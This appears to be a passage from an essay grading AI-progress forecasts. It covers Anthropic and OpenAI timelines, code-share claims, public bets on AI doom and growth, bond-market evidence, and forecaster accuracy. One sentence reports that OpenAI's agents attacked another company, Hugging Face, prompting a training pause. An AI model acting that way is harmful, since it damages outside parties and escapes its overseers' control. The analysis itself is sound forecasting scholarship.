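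The type of task matters even more. For large software projects that a computer can check easily and that need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on 1 March was already between a month and several years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. His Anthropic schedule had AI completing projects of roughly this kind only in October or November. But its main milestones concern randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company, where he thought the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

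So the same models were ahead of the schedule on one kind of work and probably behind it on another. If Greenblatt hadn't specified "randomly sampled" tasks in November, each side could now cite whichever kind supported its view.

Greenblatt responded by raising his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. His median date for a slightly weaker milestone was still early 2031. He set a good example of how to treat one's own errors by naming the prediction that had failed and saying how far off it was.

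Anthropic published its strongest evidence in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the odds kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027, when AI takes over AI research in Greenblatt's schedule. But this projection is based on only two data points. Anthropic's own models rated the work, people still supervised it, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

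METR also published an "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it as heavily redacted, and reports its claim that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. A doubling of progress needs much more than a doubling of people's speed, because research also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula, where *s* is the speed-up of the staff, is:

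pace of AI progress = ⅔ × *s*^0.55 + ⅓

The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For the pace to be 2, *s* has to be about 5.3, which would put Anthropic roughly on the schedule's September milestone. However, Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give values of *s* from about 21 down to 3.7. If METR's figure covers only research, not larger training runs, *s* has to be about 3.5.

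Other results from METR suggest that AI still isn't good enough at deciding what is worth doing. Powerful AI would need this skill to run AI research without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

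Anthropic's leaders seem less confident than their blog post suggested. Amodei's 50/50 hunch from February 2026 was for one to three years out, a period that starts in February 2027. If he spread that 50% evenly over the two years, only about 10% would fall before July 2027. If he meant any time in the next three years, about 23% would. In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that the world was probably heading for a situation in which people still set the direction of research, and a timeline in the same report listed "20XX?" as the date when models might build their successors.

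A commenter on Greenblatt's post guessed in 2025 that the forecast was a "slightly stale 'company line'" that nobody had officially withdrawn. Anthropic could show whether it still stands by the forecast by publishing its current probability for July 2027. The forecast is still open. On most measures, AI progress is behind Greenblatt's schedule, but by less than he expected. If Anthropic builds powerful AI but keeps it inside the company, outsiders may not know on 1 July 2027 whether the forecast has failed.

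### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei has also made a prediction whose deadline has passed. When he discussed AI writing 90% of code in March 2025, he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

Whether the 90% prediction came true depends on whose code he meant and what counts as written.

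| What "the code" means | Evidence | Had AI reached 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's code | Amodei claims success only for certain companies | No |
| Code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase | Probably a majority in late 2025, and over 80% in May 2026 | Probably not |
| Everything anyone at Anthropic ran, including scripts and experiments | Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more | Possibly |

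The late-2025 figure is Greenblatt's guess, and the other figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only merged lines that it could trace to Claude. People typed less than 20% of the merged lines, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

Both figures can be right. Suppose AI wrote 80% of the 100,000 lines a company merged and 98% of the 150,000 lines of throwaway scripts its staff also ran. AI then wrote about 91% of all the code. A company that wants to report 90% can do so by counting scripts that a critic could leave out.

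Anthropic's securities filing gives a higher figure for September 2026, with Claude writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged code, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company, but it took 18 months instead of six at most. The change therefore happened at a third of the predicted speed or less.

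Most listeners in March 2025 would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, because Amodei didn't mention Anthropic in that sentence. If "I think we'll be there" meant 80%, his Brier score is 0.64 on that reading and 0.04 on the reading that favours him most. The fairest grade is a miss on timing, with credit for seeing where programming was going when Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had only recently been in the low single digits.

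The prediction that AI may be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026 is harder to grade because of the word "may". Even in May 2026, AI wrote a little over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, so the prediction hadn't come true there unless "essentially all" can mean that share.

The share of code that AI writes also shows little about how much faster people work. Redwood Research cites Anthropic employees who said Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped them up by only 20 to 40%, at a time when AI was probably writing most of the company's code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that the Mythos preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI. Greenblatt estimated a factor of about 1.55 for the whole technical staff, though he used a stricter measure. He complained that Anthropic had published the survey result without saying exactly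 what it had asked. The company later conceded that the true figure in March was probably somewhat lower than four.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced dates for two AI milestones on a livestream. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported these as an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information called this a very specific prediction, but Pachocki had presented the dates as internal goals and said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

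The dates were specific, but the term "intern-level" was vague. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met and defined the term. The description had changed over the year.

| Date | How OpenAI described the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system to accelerate human research significantly |
| March 2026 | A system for tasks "that would take a person a few days" |
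| September 2026 | A system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The first description comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The second is Pachocki's, from MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026).

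OpenAI published the most important part of its definition, the length of the tasks, almost six months before the result. Pachocki's earlier sentence did not include "well-defined" or "under human direction". These qualifiers make the goal easier, but adding them was not very misleading, because most people would expect an intern to get clear tasks and some supervision.

A bigger problem is that none of the descriptions specifies how often the system has to succeed. A system that completes one in five three-day tasks "can carry out" such tasks, but most researchers would find it too unreliable to use as an intern.

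OpenAI's most quoted measurement doesn't fill this gap, because it counts how long agents run rather than what they achieve. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but an agent that spends all day on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. One agent running day and night for each researcher would already provide three agent-workdays per day. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, which also measures effort.

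The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. It left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the most open-ended research.

Over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are at most one working day long, whereas the definition mentions a few days. If each six-hour stretch of work independently had a 50% chance of needing no help, a task of 24 hours, or three working days, would need no help only about 6% of the time. This calculation is simplified, but OpenAI also says that agents need more steering as tasks get harder.

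The phrase "under human direction" allows for all of this help. OpenAI also reported that agents still did very little high-level planning.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". This is a good reason to check the result, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. In the spring, Greenblatt had already used publicly available models to complete parts of fairly straightforward safety research that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. He had to build software to coordinate them and often compensate for their poor judgement. He doesn't work for OpenAI, and his experience makes its claim more believable. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, but this is weaker evidence because he works for OpenAI.

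OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it. This deserves less credit than a successful forecast would, because the company never gave a probability and could put more effort into the goal if it was falling behind. It's less clear whether the system also passes the October test of accelerating research significantly. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it also expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest.

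### Setting the test for March 2028

OpenAI's second goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its description of that goal has already changed. In October 2025, Altman said that the company wanted to build a "true automated AI researcher" and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing one that "can work under human supervision". If people still choose all the research questions in 2028 and the system does everything else, it could fit OpenAI's newest description but not The Decoder's.

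OpenAI still has time to publish a stricter test. For example, outside researchers could write 50 research questions after OpenAI has finished training the system. The system and a group of experienced human researchers would get the same computing budget and four weeks per question, and nobody could help the system once it started. Judges would then compare the reports without knowing which came from the system. OpenAI would meet the goal if the judges rated the system's report at least as highly as the researchers' report on at least half of the questions. OpenAI could choose different numbers, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

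The test should also cover deliberate slowdowns by OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and Pachocki has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. A company shouldn't rush an unsafe system to protect its forecasting record, but "we slowed down for safety" would also be a convenient excuse for a missed date. A grader could accept it only if OpenAI had announced the slowdown and the expected delay well before March 2028.

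Someone outside the company should measure the results. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine how much AI speeds up its research, although heavy redactions make the result hard for anyone else to check. A company with a goal like OpenAI's could keep its code and research secret and still let the outside examiner publish the questions, the success rate and the number of times a person had to help.

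## What bets and market prices reveal about beliefs

OpenAI defined what it meant by a research intern and then decided for itself that the system had met the definition. In a bet, both sides have to agree on the wording in advance, and one of them will lose money.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) gave this idea its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, which urged the election forecaster Nate Silver to commit publicly to betting on the result, with the proceeds going to charity. Taxing something usually reduces its supply, so people who might have to bet should think harder before they speak. Bryan Caplan, the economist who has won 23 out of 23 bets, promises in *The Silence of the Bets* (Bet On It) never to shame anyone who loses to him, because he considers them more honourable than people who live by "loose and idle talk".

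Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would tax ideas. Caplan answered in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the obligation taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer good criticism.

### What the odds imply

In August 2026, five people used X to negotiate a bet in two days. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises to at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Output per person is calculated using only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

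MacAskill's side should accept only if it puts the chance of explosive growth above 20%, which is 60/(60 + 240) by the threshold formula for decisions, and Moll's side only if it puts the chance below 20%. The odds a person refuses can narrow the range their probability could fall in. If you would stake $1 to win $4 but not to win $3, your probability is between 20% and 25%.

People rarely publish the odds they refused, so outsiders usually see only one number, somewhere between the two bettors' beliefs. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about 25% and the other at 4%. They settled on $5,000 against $25,000, an implied probability of about 17%, but any figure between 4% and 25% would have suited them both.

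The growth bet adjusts the stakes for inflation, but not for money mattering less once people are richer. If a dollar is worth a quarter less to everyone after explosive growth, the break-even probability rises from 20% to 25%, and if it is worth half as much, to 33%.

The adjustment can also go the other way. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. If such charities would need money most during explosive growth, he could sensibly accept the bet even if he thought that growth was less than 20% likely. The person who bet on a crash treated the bet as a hedge, much as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. That person planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist weakened AI companies.

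In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok admits that the economist Noah Smith once arranged several bets so that he couldn't lose. Those bets revealed nothing about Smith's beliefs. Tabarrok argues that such arrangements are rare, because most bets are on questions that nobody can trade on elsewhere.

### Betting on the end of the world

People who bet on human extinction can't collect their winnings if they are right. *Betting on bad futures* explains a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012, in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives.

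Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in early 2017 and gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at that point.

This is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 doubles in 13 years anyway. If *r* is the real rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow, he gains from the deal only if he puts the chance of doom above

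1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2

At 2% interest, an ordinary debt of $100 grows to about $129 over 13 years. Borrowing from Caplan is cheaper on average if the chance of having to repay the $200 is below 129/200, which means the chance of doom must be above about 35%. At 5% interest, the ordinary debt grows to about $189, and the chance of doom only has to be above about 6%.

In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who also expects an AI catastrophe, accepted the same terms for larger amounts. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. The table assumes this loan lasts three and a half years.

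| Real interest rate | Chance of doom above which Yudkowsky gains | Chance of doom above which Colbourn gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 43% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% |
| 6% | He gains even at 0% | 39% |

Colbourn's bet is much better evidence of a belief in doom than Yudkowsky's, because his threshold hardly depends on the interest rate. Someone who expected the world to survive would have to face a real rate of about 22% before Colbourn's loan made sense. Yudkowsky's bet could suit even a complete sceptic with high-interest debts. Caplan's side of Yudkowsky's bet shows only that, at a 2% interest rate, he put the chance of doom below 35%, although he calls the whole idea fanciful.

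A lender also has to consider whether the borrower will repay. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky fails to repay even if the world survives. At 2% interest, Caplan should then lend only if he puts the chance of doom below 19%. He could ask Yudkowsky to set aside $200 as a guarantee, but then Yudkowsky would have less money to spend before the end than if he had never bet.

With only $100 at stake, an insincere bet also costs little. At a 2% annual discount rate, someone who privately gave doom a 10% chance would lose about $39 on average by accepting Caplan's terms, a small price for the publicity. Yudkowsky had another motive, which he asked Caplan to announce: he strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's winning streak to help it survive.

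Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind, for €10,000, which runs to the end of 2027. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as thinking that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would bring a 90% chance of doom. His opponent, who wanted to raise money for animal welfare, put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Their disagreement is much clearer from these estimates than from the odds of the bet, but the €10,000 makes it easier to believe that Colbourn meant his.

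### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- understand a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
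- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

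If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

These odds make sense for Brundage only if he was more than 91% sure of winning. They are very weak evidence of what Marcus believed, because he had good reason to accept if he put Brundage's chances below 91%. The two asked readers in a note not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

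Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks on their list, so it must manage at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. That helps to explain why 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance in an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". That count now looks too low, because AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Brundage can argue that this is one of the discoveries in the bet, but a panel of judges whom both men accept will have to decide whether a result in mathematics counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific one. The panel can also count a task that nobody has tried, if AI could do it with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's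 work. The bet is still open, and Brundage needs a lot to go right in the next thirteen months.

Caplan has a looser agreement with Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI may transform the world economy for better or worse. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if a sufficiently dramatic change happens by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether one has plausibly occurred. They avoid drafting a long contract, but Karnofsky has to trust Caplan to rule against himself.

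### When somebody refuses to bet

Marcus has not persuaded Elon Musk to bet on his forecasts. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (June 2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to bet on his forecast of artificial general intelligence. Marcus later offered to bet $1 million against each of two other forecasts by Musk, and says Musk responded to neither offer.

If Musk had considered an even-money bet and cared about the money, turning it down would show that he thought his forecast was less than 50% likely to come true. But he may never have considered it, and $1 million is trivial to him. Prominent people also receive too many challenges to answer them all. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado describes being bombarded with belligerent or odd ones, and imagines that Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, finds it exhausting.

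Suppose, hypothetically, that executives who believe their forecasts accept 3% of challenges to bet on them, and executives who don't believe theirs accept 1%. A believer is then three times as likely to accept. But believers refuse 97% of the time and non-believers 99%, a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so a refusal should hardly change anyone's mind. This holds for other percentages too, as long as almost everybody refuses.

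A forecaster may also have an honest reason to decline because the proposed test doesn't match the original claim, or because the challenger may know something the forecaster doesn't. Refusal is stronger evidence that somebody doubts their own forecast when they have agreed to the criteria, bet regularly, and still turn down odds much better than their stated probability would require. If a commentator says there's a 90% chance of a crash but won't stake $1,000 to win $1,000, they are giving up an expected gain of $800 by their own estimate, so it is fair to ask whether they meant 90%.

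### Why AI should affect interest rates

Few people bet publicly on AI, but anyone who buys a 30-year bond has a financial stake in the next 30 years. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use real interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They argue that these rates should rise if investors expect either rapid growth or extinction.

Someone who expects AI to make them rich has less reason to save and might want to borrow against their future income. Someone who expects AI to kill them has little reason to save either. If many people think one or the other, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savers. In a simple version of the standard model,

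real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + *γ* × expected growth

where *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. An extinction risk of 2% a year adds only 2 points, so fear of extinction would be much harder to detect.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Either investors were right that it was a long way off, or they were badly underestimating how close it was. The conclusion relies on the theory that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. In support of it, Chow and colleagues found that real rates had historically been correlated with later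 growth.

However, expecting transformative AI may lower interest rates rather than raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth also brings better products. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040 that doesn't exist today, people might want to save more.

The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that give different answers about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. In his *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save to own a larger share of the AI systems, and interest rates rise. In a newer model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Here AI enriches people who own risky assets, but people who hold safe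 bonds don't share in the gains. The bondholders want more protection, so they accept a lower return. An outsider who sees low rates therefore can't tell whether investors expect little from AI or expect it to transform the economy and leave many people behind.

### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a new model, yields on long-term government bonds should move around its release. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

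Yields fell, and at some maturities the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the movements around release dates could be luck. They chose random dates from the same years 5,000 times and counted how often equally large movements appeared. In another test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13.

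The table shows how probable such extreme movements would be if the releases had no effect, after adjusting for the many kinds of bond the researchers tested.

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13% | 15% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 30 | 4% | 12% |
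| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 15 | 98% | 100% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 30 | 74% | 100% |

This is fairly good evidence that investors responded to faster AI progress. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, covering only 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, and the pattern held when they added a busy 2025. It also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the mood of the news. But leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates can make it statistically insignificant.

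The timing is also a little awkward, because yields started to fall two to three weeks before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, since outsiders often test models early. Their clearest example is METR's access to GPT-4.5, which began only seven days before that model's release.

Investors' reasoning is harder to infer. In the standard model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. For the second explanation to hold, investors in 2022 must have put the annual chance of such an outcome at 2.93% or more, and AI progress must have reassured them since. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

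Maresca's newer model offers one explanation of how expected growth from AI could lower bond yields. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the extra money. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron propose a third: growth makes the US government a safer borrower because tax revenue rises much faster than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully allowed for it. Around the 17 AI releases they considered, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By that ratio, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 points per release, whereas under the standard model, the same fall would mean they had cut their forecasts.

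If lenders had come to see the government as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. This counts against the explanation, but it doesn't show which of the others is right.

The kind of release may matter too. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) follows up the same study and finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

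Company spending suggests higher growth expectations than bond prices do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and infer that expectations of economic growth must be high, though very uncertain. Yet Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the 2023 argument, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates when he recorded the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) in March.

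### Why don't pessimists trade on it?

Anyone who thinks the market is wrong about AI has a chance to make money, and Cowen has challenged people who expect a catastrophe to explain why they don't take it. He calls people's investments their "real bets", and a pessimist with an ordinary portfolio seems to be betting that no catastrophe will come. Caplan similarly says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the few years they expect to have left, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

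Someone who correctly expects an AI catastrophe could still lose money by selling AI shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. AI companies could become enormously profitable before anything goes wrong. A trader who has $10,000 and sells $10,000 of borrowed shares will lose everything if the price doubles, even if it later falls to zero. And if the catastrophe comes without warning, prices won't fall until nobody is left to profit. Someone who expects a boom and then a sudden catastrophe might do better to buy AI shares.

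Borrowing avoids the problem of collecting the winnings, but it makes sense only for someone who is very worried. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 at a real rate of 5% and wants a single repayment of about $16,300 in ten years. To someone who discounts the future by 2% a year, that repayment is worth about $13,400 today, so the loan is worth taking only if the chance of never having to repay it is above 25%. A person who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 10% should not borrow, so Caplan's complaint doesn't apply to them. It is stronger against Colbourn, but most banks want monthly repayments, and most people value an extra $10,000 of spending this year less than the same amount spread over ten.

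Chow and colleagues' theory suggests a trade that could pay off before any catastrophe. If real interest rates are going to rise, a pessimist can sell long-term bonds short. When the real yield on a bond that makes one payment in 30 years rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by about 44%. The seller profits as soon as other investors become worried. But the trade fails if they become worried too late, or if worry lowers rates instead of raising them. Yields fell around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so someone who made this trade just before each release would, on average, have lost money.

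Pessimists can't correct the market by themselves either. Lustig, Kung and Paron put the market value of US government debt at about $32 trillion. If everyone who expects an AI catastrophe had a combined $10 billion to invest, that would be 0.03% of the total. Even if they all traded on their beliefs, the price would still mostly reflect what everyone else thinks.

Cowen's challenge works best against people who are confident about both the outcome and the date, and who have an affordable way to trade on that view. For everyone else, an ordinary portfolio is weak evidence of what they believe. Tabarrok, despite his enthusiasm for bets, agrees that portfolios don't reveal beliefs, because trading is costly and there are far fewer assets than possible futures. Nobody sells a share that pays out only if US output per person grows by 15% in a year, so MacAskill had to find someone, Moll, to bet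 with.

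## Whether past accuracy shows whom to trust on AI risk

If MacAskill wins his bet with Moll, people may trust him more on other questions about AI, including whether it will kill everyone. That would make sense only if people who are right about growth also tend to be right about catastrophe. Nobody can check this directly, but one tournament has tested whether more and less accurate forecasters disagree about the danger.

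The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast threats to humanity and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

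There was some reason to believe both groups. The experts knew the subject, and the superforecasters had made unusually accurate short-term forecasts on other subjects.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

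| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would show that the experts' forecasts made these results about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But the results are related, because the same few companies' language models produced most of this progress and two of the tests are in mathematics. If the four results amount to a single observation of average strength, the ratio is a little under 3.

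The experts may also expect technology to advance faster than the superforecasters do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

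Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be luck. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the scores could distinguish tournament participants from the public, but not one group of participants from another. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so for short-term questions, combining forecasts matters much more than choosing the right group.

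The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero. With 169 people, luck alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Scores based on 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Still, these results don't support choosing an estimate of AI risk based on who did best on the early questions.

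Using past accuracy to decide whom to trust on AI risk could go badly wrong. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. Applied to human extinction, that rule gives a probability of zero every year, and it would be right every year until everyone died. Its success with hydrogen prices is therefore no reason to stop worrying about extinction.

### How many questions it takes

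Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is truly 0.02 better than another's on average, but the difference on a single question varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the typical error in the measured difference is

0.2/√*n*

To tell the forecasters apart with reasonable confidence, this error should be no more than 0.01, which is half the true difference. That takes 400 questions. After 38 questions, the typical error is 0.032, and the worse forecaster will be ahead about 27% of the time.

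Even with 400 questions, the measured lead will exceed two typical errors only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the lead as to increase it. An 80% chance of a clear result would take nearly 800.

AI questions are also related to each other. If a new training method makes models much better at reasoning, scores will rise in mathematics, programming and science together, and a forecaster who saw it coming will win on all of them. When every pair of questions has a correlation of *ρ* in the score difference, *n* questions are worth only

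*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 400 questions are worth about ten, and no number of extra questions of the same kind would raise the total above ten. Asking about a fifth mathematics test therefore helps much less than asking about something different, such as regulation or how models behave in safety tests.

Nobody has hundreds of independent, scored forecasts from the best-known people in the AI risk debate, so their supporters and critics have to rely on a few memorable predictions.

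### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay about "death with dignity", which treats extinction from AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, worried that the essay was frightening people who trusted Yudkowsky without weighing the arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

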